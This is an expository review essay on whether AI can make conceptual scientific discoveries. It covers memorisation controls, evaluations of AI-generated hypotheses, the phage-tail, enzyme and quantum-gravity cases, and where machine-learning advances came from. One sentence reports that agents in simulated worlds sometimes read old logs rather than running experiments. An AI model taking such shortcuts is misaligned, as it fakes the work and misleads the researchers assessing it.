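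Models that might be strong enough to discover relativity can't be tested on it, because their training data already includes it. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, try to get around this by restating landmark discoveries as puzzles without their field's vocabulary. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) illustrates how difficult it is to disguise relativity this way. A model with 20 billion weights was shown pairs of rival explanations and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the evidence, such as Einstein's account of fast-moving bodies rather than Lorentz's, which relied on the ether. It was right 87% of the time with the original names in place, but only 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, when the researchers replaced every name.

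On the relativity pair, however, the model still scored 100%, because the expression (1 − *v*²)<sup>−1/2</sup> is recognisable whatever the letters stand for. Memory probably doesn't explain the whole drop elsewhere, because accuracy also fell, from 83% to 25%, on two cases that the researchers had made up. Meaningful names therefore seem to help a model reason as well as remember.

### Discoveries made after the cutoff

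Wolf suggests testing a current model on a recent discovery that it should not know about, and seeing whether it asks the right questions. This lets researchers use the strongest models, trained on the best available text. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tried something similar, comparing agents' scores on recent research findings published before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. Among findings of similar difficulty, the agents did not consistently score higher on the earlier ones. This is weak evidence that memorisation did not inflate their scores, since the samples were small and the cutoff dates approximate.

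Some researchers test earlier cutoff dates by restricting what a current model can look up. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes a system that proposed research questions using evidence from before 2021. Between 2021 and 2026, scientists engaged with all of the questions and answered two. One of those two had singled out a published conclusion that later work refuted, which is impressive. But the fact that scientists engaged with every question suggests that the standard was too easy, since in five years they will touch on almost any sensible question. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) also points out that blocking later papers from a search doesn't remove what a model already learned from them in training.

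The main drawback of testing models on discoveries made after their cutoff is that few conceptual breakthroughs are available. A model may be obsolete within a year, while a field can take a decade to agree that an idea has changed it. One remedy would be to store today's best models unchanged and test them in the 2030s on the discoveries that have proved important by then.

Researchers can test whether AI discovers new laws by inventing a world whose laws nobody has written about. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) argues that if AI could find simple theories in such worlds but not in ours, the obstacle might be that the remaining laws of physics are too complicated or too hard to test. Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model trained on orbital mechanics several simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and it produced a different incorrect law for each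 one. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, built a set of worlds with hidden rules for agents to discover, and found that when old logs were visible, agents sometimes read them instead of experimenting.

*EurekaBench* (2026) has agents run long series of experiments on problems such as the flow of ice shelves, then grades the mechanisms they propose separately for predictive accuracy and scientific insight. The agents beat human scientists on accuracy but did much worse on insight. General relativity would have looked unremarkable on accuracy in 1915, when its only visible improvement was a tiny correction to the predicted orbit of Mercury.

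According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the strongest evidence would be success on an open problem, with the question, the available information and the human contributions all recorded before anyone knows the result. Physicists have started to work on open problems with AI, but without that degree of control. On 25 November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran released an 83-page paper proposing a new approach to quantum gravity, which he developed with GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that he used about 400 million tokens and that the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim has already pointed to problems the AI introduced. If the approach holds up, someone will have to go through those tokens to determine whether the idea came from Chandrasekaran or the AI.

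## Does AI produce new ideas in the sciences outside mathematics?

Lean could check OpenAI's proof about fluids within a day, but no program can check Chandrasekaran's approach to quantum gravity or a hypothesis about how bacteria exchange genes. In most of science, experts have to judge whether an idea is worth pursuing, and then someone has to test it. Both steps take a long time, and experts sometimes reject good ideas and endorse bad ones.

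Woit's *Theoretical Physics Slop* describes a case in which reviewers were too lenient. The journal *Physics Letters B* published a paper based on an idea from GPT-5. Jonathan Oppenheim, who has also criticised Chandrasekaran's preprint, studied the paper and concluded that it was wrong. He expects many more such papers to pass review because they look technically correct.

In another case, experts initially scored a model too low. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bangalore, and his colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading researcher about a day. According to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026), they first gave GPT-6 Astra nearly 90%. When they showed the model their own answers to find out where it had gone wrong, it identified subtle errors in those answers, and its corrected score was 49 out of 50. One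 of the faulty answers came from Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who now has the model check one of his old papers every day. According to *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), the problems tested whether a model could apply known methods. The score is therefore little evidence about whether AI can produce new ideas.

Experiments are more reliable than opinions, but they yield far fewer results. A proof checker can check thousands of attempted proofs overnight, while a study in mice may take months to test one hypothesis. This makes it harder to train a model on scientific hypotheses by reinforcement learning, and harder for an agent to find out which of its ideas are bad. We should therefore expect slower results outside mathematics, even if models are equally good at coming up with ideas there.

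### What 6,749 scientists thought of AI's hypotheses

The largest expert evaluation of AI-generated research ideas is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 121,640 preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and invited their authors to judge hypotheses that AI had generated from their work. About 68% of the preprints were in biology, 20% in medicine, and the rest in social science and chemistry.

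For each paper, OpenAI's model o3-mini extracted the puzzle it addressed, the relevant background and the authors' hypotheses. A filter discarded any puzzle or background that revealed the hypotheses. The researchers then gave the puzzle and background to 26 models and asked for new hypotheses. Nineteen were ordinary chat models, five were reasoning models that work through a problem before answering, and two were "deep research" agents that could search the web. All 26 date from 2025 or earlier.

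Each scientist received five hypotheses, chosen to differ as much as possible, and rated each from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt it. After removing careless responses, Bao and colleagues had 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists. There was only about one respondent for every 18 preprints, but respondents resembled those who did not respond in age, productivity, citations and subject.

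"Diverge" in the title refers to how much the hypotheses differed in meaning. Different chat models produced much the same ideas. The reasoning models' ideas were more varied, and they also differed from the scientists' ideas. The results were inconclusive on whether reasoning models were more or less varied than people, so this half of the title is clearly true only of chat models.

To "negate" is to propose a null hypothesis, a claim that there is no effect or relationship, such as that a drug does nothing for a disease. Scientists seldom proposed null hypotheses, and every model, including the agents with web access, proposed them even less often. Bao and colleagues make a stronger claim in the abstract, that no model proposes them spontaneously. They suspect that the cause is missing training data, because journals prefer positive results and most failures go unpublished.

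That is a plausible explanation and a real weakness, but proposing null hypotheses is not the same as challenging a field's concepts. William Farr's correlation between low ground and cholera, for example, needed a new explanation, and a null hypothesis would have been false. The prompts also asked for hypotheses without asking for null ones, so the result shows what the models do by default. A researcher who wants a null hypothesis can request one.

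In their ratings, scientists deciding whether to adopt an idea gave its probability of being true about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty. They also preferred ideas that resembled their own, even though they rated those as less novel. These preferences are sensible for planning next year's experiments, but they would probably lead a scientist to turn down a strange idea that was correct, and so could cause them to miss a conceptual breakthrough.

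Scientists are well placed to judge hypotheses derived from their own papers, because nobody knows the puzzle better. But before the AI starts, the scientist has already noticed the puzzle and decided what background matters, which is a large part of what Einstein did in 1907. The scientist has also already settled on a different answer. And because the scientists didn't rate hypotheses from other people alongside the AI's, we can't tell from the AI's middling scores whether a colleague would have done better.

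Bao and colleagues also tested whether AI could replace the human judges, which matters because many discovery systems use one model to rank another's ideas. No AI judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists'. The best general-purpose judge gave almost every idea a similar, fairly good rating, and its ratings correctly predicted which of two ideas a scientist had considered more novel only 43% of the time.

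However, the same judge was right 61% of the time when it compared the two ideas directly, although its answers changed when the researchers reworded the question. Two peer reviewers agree about as often on which of two conference papers is better. The researchers also trained a small model on the scientists' ratings, and it reached 69% for novelty in biology. A model can therefore learn some of a field's current taste. Bao and colleagues argue that it is harder to learn how that taste should change, which a conceptual breakthrough may require.

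### Ideas before and after someone tries them

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University compared AI's research ideas with people's. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing to write proposals, and built a system on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write others on the same topics. A program rewrote all the proposals in a similar style so that reviewers couldn't easily tell which ones AI had written. Seventy-nine experts gave the AI proposals an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ones 4.84.

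The human proposals were probably not the researchers' best, since most had thought of their idea on the spot for the study. Only about 5% of the 4,000 ideas the system generated on each topic were distinct.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same team then had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned proposal and write a short paper about the results. When reviewers judged these papers, scores for both novelty and effectiveness fell much more for AI's ideas than for the human ones. AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored slightly higher on many measures.

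Artiles and colleagues similarly found that random combinations of techniques looked respectable as proposals but did badly in experiments. A proposal can seem novel because other researchers have avoided an idea that doesn't work. Both of Si's studies used ideas from a 2024 model, so current models may not have the same gap between proposals and results. But the studies give a good reason to discount any evaluation that judges only the proposal, including the one by Bao and colleagues.

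### Google's AI co-scientist and the phage tails

In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, a set of agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London tested it on a question they had spent years answering, before they had published their answer.

The question concerned phages, viruses that infect bacteria. Many consist of a head, which holds DNA, and a tail, which attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. Some pieces of DNA inside bacteria spread by building their own heads and using tails from phages. Researchers had found nearly identical pieces in different bacterial species, which was puzzling because a phage usually infects only a few kinds of bacteria. The Imperial team's experiments showed that the heads can join with tails from different phages, and each kind of tail lets the DNA enter different hosts. After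 two days, the AI co-scientist ranked this explanation first among five.

Critics pointed out that the team had published a key part of the answer in 2023. New Scientist reported that the material the researchers gave the system included this paper, which described these pieces of DNA as taking tails from phages. Penadés agreed that all the parts of the answer were already in print, though in different places.

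But the 2023 paper contained only part of the answer. The team then thought the heads could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that heads could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. New Scientist suggested the system may have succeeded because it missed the restriction that had held the researchers back.

By the working test, the existing parts were the facts that these pieces of DNA take tails from phages and that tails determine which bacteria a phage can enter. The system added the proposal that they use tails from many phages. This is recombination, like Swanson's fish oil hypothesis, and also a small abduction, since it explains a surprising observation. It gave other scientists nothing new to work with, because the Imperial team already had the experimental result. If the team had tested the system several years earlier, it might have saved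 them a lot of work.

This case is better evidence than most because the full answer was unpublished and experiments had confirmed it. But the researchers gave the system the question and the most relevant paper, and one success isn't enough to show how often its top-ranked hypothesis is wrong.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

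If the Copenhagen account is right, people had already identified the system as worth studying, and some of Claude's apparent insight may have come from their unpublished results, which a literature search would not reveal. To work out what Claude added, someone would need to compare the group's messages with Claude's replies, in order. The same problem arose with Buckmaster's drafts on fluid equations, and it will probably become more common as scientists share unfinished work with models and later want to assess what those models discovered.

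An enzyme can still pass the last part of the working test regardless of who found it first. If other laboratories can reproduce its activity and find a use for it, the discovery is valuable, as CRISPR was. That would not settle what Claude contributed to it.

### A new approach to quantum gravity

Chandrasekaran's preprint is the most ambitious of these claims and the hardest to judge. Physicists usually describe quantum gravity as small ripples on a fixed spacetime. This works at low energies, but more precise calculations give infinite answers that the usual methods can't remove. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, avoids a fixed spacetime as follows:

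1. Take two events, one later than the other. The light spreading out from the first and the light converging on the second enclose a region called a causal diamond.
2. Solve Einstein's equations on the boundary of this region without quantum mechanics. This leaves only the quantities that one can choose freely.
3. Turn those quantities into quantum ones with the standard recipe, in which a classical relation such as {*q*, *p*} = 1 becomes *qp* − *pq* = *i*ħ, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π.
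4. Join neighbouring diamonds by adding up all the possible states of the boundary they share, until they cover the region of interest.

Without a fixed spacetime, there is no ready-made clock. For a clock, Chandrasekaran uses the distance light travels along the boundary, in a suitable unit, before it reaches the corner where the two light cones meet. Gravitational waves change this distance. He argues that limiting the distance therefore limits the waves, so a diamond of limited size has only a finite number of quantum states. In a simplified two-dimensional model, where gravity has no waves, the number of states is infinite.

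He reports a finite answer for a process in which a pair of gravitons, the quantum particles of gravity, appears and disappears. The usual step-by-step approximation gives infinity for it. He also recovers Einstein's equations at large scales and the known formula for a black hole's entropy, a quarter of its surface area in natural units.

Most of the parts existed before. In his introduction, Chandrasekaran credits earlier researchers with identifying the freely chosen quantities on such a boundary, working out the relations between them, and finding a rule for joining regions. Others had already done the equivalent calculation in three dimensions, where gravity has no waves. He claims to add a version for four dimensions that includes the waves and still gives finite sums. If it holds up, it would be a major advance, but it would extend an existing programme, much as the Navier–Stokes proof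 did.

Physicists disagree sharply about whether he has added even that. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki" odnaleziony* reports that Oppenheim thinks the paper is far from a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems. Oppenheim had Claude review it, and Claude listed more than ten faults. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer finds nothing testable in the paper and considerable overlap with published ideas. Woit dismisses it as worthless and as publicity for OpenAI. Chandrasekaran also works there, although the paper gives only his Stanford affiliation. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri is more impressed and thinks the work would have taken years before AI.

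Some of these criticisms are more useful than others. Woit says he has seen thousands of papers with similar claims, which is a reason for low expectations but doesn't identify an error. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* notes that Oppenheim has a rival theory. A critic summarised by the Russian technology site iXBT makes a more specific objection. In general relativity, the physics must not depend on the choice of coordinates. According to the critic, Chandrasekaran includes this requirement among his axioms but never shows that a consistent theory satisfying all of them exists. A finite answer would be much less interesting if the construction behind it broke this rule.

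Xataka lists other gaps that the preprint acknowledges. The theory covers only space without matter, and the argument that the diamond contains any states at all relies on a step described in a footnote as heuristic. The theory also makes no prediction that anyone can currently measure. Recovering the black hole formula is a good check, but Chandrasekaran knew it in advance. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), published a few days before the preprint, distinguishes between explaining a known result and predicting a new one. Physicists already have string theory and loop quantum gravity, but no experiment favours either.

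It is also unclear which ideas came from GPT-6 Astra. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) describes an October talk in which Chandrasekaran explained how he used AI agents on a different problem about black holes. He chose the question, set the physical assumptions and judged whether the answers mattered, while the agents calculated, tried alternatives and revised arguments. If he worked the same way here, he framed the problem, and AI made it practical for one person to pursue.

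Nobody knows yet whether this paper lets other physicists do anything they couldn't do before. It may well not, and finding out may take years.

AI has a better record on physics problems within an accepted theory. In early 2026 Andrew Strominger of Harvard University brought OpenAI a problem about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. He chose one that several physicists had failed to solve but understood well enough to state clearly. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer and an internal model proved it after a 12-hour run. The physicists spent a week checking the solution by hand and writing it up. Strominger said he briefly felt he was working with a creative person, but added that this was "all psychological".

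AI might also help people make their own breakthroughs. Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI, wanted to extend a 1998 result by Martin Lüscher on how to define certain particles on a grid of points. He proposed a strategy, and GPT-6 Astra led the proof and checked parts of it in Lean. Woit takes this work much more seriously, and notes in *AI and Chiral Fermions* that, as far as he knows, Craig had never written a paper on that subject before. Because of Jones's burden of knowledge, a physicist would normally need years of preparation to contribute to such a technical field. If AI can supply the missing expertise, more people may be able to bring their ideas to problems in other fields, even if the models never produce a new concept.

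### Science as a whole

Individual cases are easy to cherry-pick, so some researchers have looked for AI's effects across millions of papers. The best known of these studies is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans published in *Nature* in 2026. They used a language model to identify papers that relied on AI among 41.3 million in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

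As a group, AI-assisted papers covered a range of topics about 5% narrower than that of other papers, measured by how widely they spread out when a program placed similar papers close together. Engagement between scientists, measured by how often papers building on the same earlier work cited each other, was 22% lower. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards topics that already have plenty of data.

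The study compares scientists who chose to use AI with those who didn't. Ambitious scientists with large laboratories may adopt new tools sooner, and they would publish more anyway. The study's data also go back to 1980, so much of the "AI" in it is software that classifies images or predicts properties from data. Its results apply more to those tools than to language models that propose hypotheses.

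By contrast, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found that most trends in vocabulary, structure and collaboration did not change much after 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. They analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers to test whether trends had changed direction. Some words did become much more common, including "underscore", while the use of "delve" rose and then fell as people learned to associate it with AI.

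They measured the variety of topics by taking random pairs of papers and calculating how different their words were. If *p* and *q* are the shares of a given word in two papers and *m* is the average of *p* and *q*, the distance between the papers is

√(½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*))

where each sum runs over all the words. Two papers with identical proportions score 0, and two with no words in common score 1. The average distance stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but it had been falling since well before 2022. It also seemed to fall sharply in biology and medicine after 2022, until the researchers noticed that journals had been adding standard text about licences and authors' roles. Removing 105 such phrases eliminated most of the decline.

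Bao and colleagues ran a similar analysis alongside their survey, so there are three large studies to compare.

| Study | Papers | Period | Range of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | 41.3 million in the natural sciences | 1980–2025 | About 5% narrower in research that used AI |
| Bao and colleagues | 38.9 million in medicine and social science | 2010–2025 | In medicine, wider at first after ChatGPT, then narrower |
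| Bekkerman and colleagues | 2.5 million in five disciplines | 2015–2025 | Little change that they could attribute to language models |

Bao and colleagues also found that the share of papers with no null claims in their abstracts had been falling, then rose after ChatGPT's release. That is consistent with the models' tendency not to propose null hypotheses. It could also be that scientists ask chatbots to polish their abstracts, and this makes the findings sound more positive. Licence text is unlikely to explain the result, since it seldom appears in abstracts.

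A narrower range of topics is a poor sign of whether anyone has had a new idea. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) raises the worry that AI will produce many incremental results while paradigm shifts become rarer, and a fall in variety would fit that. But a successful new concept can also narrow a field for a while, because researchers drop other work to pursue it. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the fall in variety in computer science largely to researchers converging on deep learning and generative AI. Variety is also averaged over millions of papers, so one paper with a revolutionary idea would not visibly change it.

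The *Nature* study and the one by Bekkerman and colleagues both record what scientists chose to do with AI, so neither can detect an ability that nobody used. So far, scientists have mostly used AI to analyse data, search the literature and improve their prose. If a model could identify the weakest assumption in immunology, but immunologists asked it only to fix their grammar, their papers would look the same as they do now. Testing for this ability would require asking models for such assumptions in many fields, having experts choose some to test without knowing which came from AI, and paying for the experiments.

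## Has machine learning advanced by recombination or by new concepts?

Machine learning is a good field for tracing where ideas come from, because its main papers are recent, most state what they borrowed, and researchers can run an old method next to a new one. Seven advances did much to produce today's AI systems: backpropagation, convolutional networks, residual connections, the Transformer, diffusion models, scaling laws, and RL with verifiers. Nearly all of their parts already existed. The new step usually came from people who had worked out what was blocking the field, even when they found the solution elsewhere.

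### Backpropagation and convolutional networks

In the 1960s researchers could train a network with one layer of adjustable weights but had no good way to train one with several. When a deep network gives a wrong answer, it isn't obvious which of the earlier weights to change. A researcher could nudge each weight in turn and rerun the network, but a network with a billion weights would need a billion runs for one adjustment. Backpropagation does the same job for about the cost of a few runs. If a weight *w* affects an intermediate value *h*, which affects the output *y* and therefore the error *E*, the chain rule of calculus gives

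∂E/∂w = ∂E/∂y × ∂y/∂h × ∂h/∂w

The program calculates these factors from the output backwards, so it can reuse the factors for later layers when it reaches earlier ones.

Backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks, relies on the chain rule, which dates from the seventeenth century. Seppo Linnainmaa described the efficient backward calculation in 1970 as a way to track rounding errors, and Paul Werbos later proposed using it for neural networks. But most researchers took it up only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* in 1986. They showed that a network's middle layers learned useful descriptions that nobody had programmed. For example, a network trained on family trees learned to encode which generation each person belonged to. Although the mathematics was borrowed, this was a conceptual change, because researchers could then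 ask what a network might learn to represent instead of deciding that for it.

The layout of convolutional networks comes from neuroscience. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge at one angle in one place, and others that respond to the same edge across a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers modeled on the two kinds of cell. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a related design with backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes.

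A convolutional network applies the same small detector everywhere in an image. A 5 by 5 detector has 25 weights, whereas connecting every pixel of a 32 by 32 image to every unit in a layer of the same size takes more than a million. Having fewer weights made it practical to train on photographs, and a convolutional network's victory in a 2012 image-recognition contest started the current boom in deep learning. The design borrows from the brain only in part, since brains have no known way to copy one cell's connections to all the others.

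### Residual connections

As researchers built deeper networks, they found that beyond a certain depth, extra layers made a network worse even on the images it had trained on. In principle, the extra layers should have done no harm, because they could pass their input along unchanged, but training rarely reached that solution.

Kaiming He and his colleagues at Microsoft fixed this in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) by changing what each block of layers has to learn. Given an input *x*, the block outputs *x* + *F*(*x*) instead of *F*(*x*), so it leaves *x* unchanged when *F* is zero, and training can easily push *F* towards zero. Highway networks, published earlier the same year, already had connections that skip layers, but controlled them with gates that had their own weights. *Residual CNDS* (2016) points out that the Microsoft version has no extra weights and adds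 almost no computation.

Residual networks are a clear case of an advance that came from deep immersion in a field. In 2015, a Microsoft team found that adding layers to an already deep network could raise its error even on the training data. They fixed this by simplifying highway networks, an idea only months old, into a shortcut that adds the input of a block of layers to its output. Their networks, with up to 152 layers, won that year's ImageNet contest, and almost every large model since has used the same shortcut.

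### The Transformer

Before 2017 the leading translation programs were recurrent networks, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory). A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a running summary. Early versions compressed the whole sentence into a list of numbers of fixed length, however long the sentence was. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this limited the quality of translations. In their method, called attention, the program looks back over the source sentence for each word it writes and gives more weight to the relevant parts.

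Their program still contained a recurrent network, which can't process the thousandth word until it has processed the other 999. Chips that can do thousands of calculations at once therefore spend much of their time waiting. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and relied on attention alone. In their design, the Transformer, each attention layer works as follows:

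1. Learned weights turn each word's numbers into three new lists: a query, which describes the information that would help to interpret the word, a key, which describes the information available from the word, and a value, which carries that information.
2. The layer scores every pair of words by multiplying the query of one by the key of the other, number by number, and adding up the results.
3. It divides the scores by √*d*, where *d* is the length of each key, and uses the softmax function to turn them into weights that add up to 1.
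4. Each word's new representation is the weighted average of all the values.

With the queries, keys and values stacked into tables *Q*, *K* and *V*, the whole layer is

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

If "it" in "The cup fell off the shelf and it broke" has a scaled score of 2 with "cup" and 0 with "shelf", and we ignore the other words, softmax gives "cup" a weight of *e*²/(*e*² + 1), or 88%. The new representation of "it" therefore mostly contains information about the cup. Dividing by √*d* keeps the scores moderate. If a key has 64 numbers of typical size 1, unscaled scores vary by about 8, and softmax would put almost all the weight on one word, which makes the gradients used in training very small.

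In a text of 1,000 words, a layer compares a million pairs of words, but it can compare them all at once. Any two words are also one step apart, instead of up to 999. On English-to-German translation, the Transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier system, a combination of several models, scored 26.36 and used more than three times as much computation to train.

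Vaswani and colleagues borrowed attention and residual connections, and others had already used attention within a single sentence. Several teams had tried to avoid step-by-step processing by using convolutional networks. The new claim was that a translation program didn't need recurrence at all. Kekulé's step with benzene was similar, because he too dropped a requirement that his colleagues had taken for granted. Dropping recurrence also let developers train on far more text than before, which led to large language models.

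### Diffusion models

Image generators needed an idea from further away. To generate realistic images, a program needs some way to represent how probable every possible image is. One flexible approach gives each image *x* a positive score φ(*x*) and divides by the total:

*p*(*x*) = φ(*x*) / *Z*

Here *Z* is the sum of the scores of all possible images. A colour image only 32 pixels square has about 10<sup>7,398</sup> possible versions, so nobody can calculate *Z* directly. Simpler formulas avoid the sum but can't describe photographs. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) lists nine partial remedies for this conflict, one of which Jascha Sohl-Dickstein had developed himself.

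Their solution came from the physics of systems that are changing, such as ink spreading through water. If a diffusion process goes in small enough steps, each step backwards has the same mathematical form as a step forwards. They used this to build a generator:

1. Take a training image and repeatedly fade it slightly while adding a little random noise: *x*<sub>t</sub> = √(1 − β) *x*<sub>t−1</sub> + √β ε. Here ε is fresh noise and β is a small number that can change from step to step. If β is always 0.01, less than 1% of the original image's strength remains after 1,000 steps.
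2. Train a network to reverse one step at a time. Because the steps are small, each reversal follows a bell curve, and the network only has to learn its centre and spread.
3. To make a new image, start with pure noise and apply the learned reversals in order.

The program never needs *Z*, because every small step has a known probability. Generating data by learning to reverse its gradual destruction was a new idea in machine learning, so the method, like natural selection, was both a recombination of ideas from distant fields and a conceptual breakthrough.

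The idea behind diffusion models came from physics, but it took more than five years of machine learning research before popular image generators could use it. *Semantic Image Synthesis via Diffusion Models* (2022) notes that the early models could not produce high-quality images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel improved them in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) by finding a connection with score matching, a technique that machine learning researchers already used. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) then cut the steps needed to make an image by about a factor of ten.

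### Scaling laws and RL with verifiers

Scaling laws describe how a model's error falls as it grows. In the form that Jordan Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, the error is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of training text, and researchers fit the other quantities to experiments. Power laws like these are common in physics and statistics. The obstacle was practical, since nobody wanted to spend millions of dollars on a training run without knowing what to expect. With a scaling law, developers could predict the result from small runs and decide how to divide a budget between a larger model and more text.

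In 2020, Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law that recommended training models on too little text. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small models in the experiments and to weights that Kaplan's team had not counted. The correction, known as Chinchilla scaling after DeepMind's model, required careful measurement but no new concept.

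RL with verifiers combines a trained language model, an old learning method and a verifier, all of which already existed. It led to the reasoning models that first appeared in 2024. The main obstacle had been that models never earned a reward, which also stopped some of Qu's small models from learning. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that RL started to work partly because training data had made language models good enough to succeed some of the time. If so, the combination became useful because one of its parts improved, without a new concept of learning.

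### A few large changes or many small ones?

Histories of famous papers exaggerate the role of big ideas because minor adjustments rarely get written about. Measurements of algorithmic efficiency offer a partial check on this bias. A training method is more efficient if it needs less computation to reach a given level of performance. Efficiency gains combine by multiplication, so researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale.

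Suppose efficiency improves threefold each year, for a gain of 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243-fold, after five years. If a single change of architecture produced a tenfold gain, its share on a logarithmic scale is log 10 / log 243, or about 42%. The remaining 24-fold gain could come from eight smaller improvements of about 50% each.

| Study | Total gain | Large changes (share on a logarithmic scale) | Everything else |
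|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 22,000-fold, 2014–2023 | Transformer: 7.2-fold (20%) | 80%, not broken down |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | 3,360-fold over an LSTM by 2023 | Transformer: 352-fold (72%); Chinchilla scaling: 3.7-fold (16%) | About 12%, from smaller changes |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | About 6-fold a year | Not estimated | Not estimated |

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a scaling law to 231 published models, with added terms that let efficiency improve over time. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. They estimated that the Transformer improved efficiency by between 3.3-fold and 45.7-fold, which would be 12% to 38% of the total gain. The rest did not necessarily come from small changes, because their method can't measure individual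 innovations and also counts improvements in data.

Gundlach and colleagues instead ran experiments in which they switched components of small models on and off, and found that most improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so the components together gave a 7.9-fold improvement over an LSTM, rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying their individual gains. The Transformer's large share appeared only when they trained models of different sizes and extrapolated the trends to 2023 computing budgets. Their largest models had about 30 million weights, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude as heroic.

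The newest of the three estimates comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which uses results on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a common scale of ability. It separates the effect of computation from everything else by comparing models of different sizes that share a training recipe. The three suitable families gave gains of 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold a year, with a full uncertainty range of 1-fold to 50-fold. The study also found that the best models' abilities began to improve almost twice as fast in 2024. Every model that set a new record after October of that year was a reasoning model, but the apparent acceleration started several months before the first of them.

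### Why scale complicates the split

Suppose an old method's reducible error (the part that training can remove) falls in proportion to *C*<sup>−α</sup> as computation *C* grows, and a new method's falls faster, in proportion to *C*<sup>−β</sup>. The new method's efficiency gain is then proportional to

*C*<sup>1 − α/β</sup>

If α is three quarters of β, the gain grows as the fourth root of *C*, so the same idea produces ten times the gain when 10,000 times as much computation is used.

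Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern with the Transformer, whose advantage over an LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at the weaker of two performance levels to 29-fold at the stronger. They extrapolated an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets and 352-fold at 2023 budgets. A study that measures progress by year would count that increase as algorithmic progress after 2017, even though the main idea already existed.

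In the five-year illustration, suppose the new architecture gives only a threefold gain at a smaller scale, while the other changes still give a 24-fold gain. The total gain falls from 243-fold to 73-fold, and the architecture's share falls from 42% to 26%. Both shares are correct for their scale, but a laboratory with a small budget would attribute less of the progress to the architecture.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger Transformers with one modern refinement becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at twofold, which amounts to no progress by that measure.

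A good idea can also look unpromising at small scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues note that older designs such as the LSTM can be more efficient than the Transformer in very small models, so someone who tested both only at that size might have rejected the Transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case, in which better algorithms add nothing until there is enough computation to use them.

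### Computation, data and ideas

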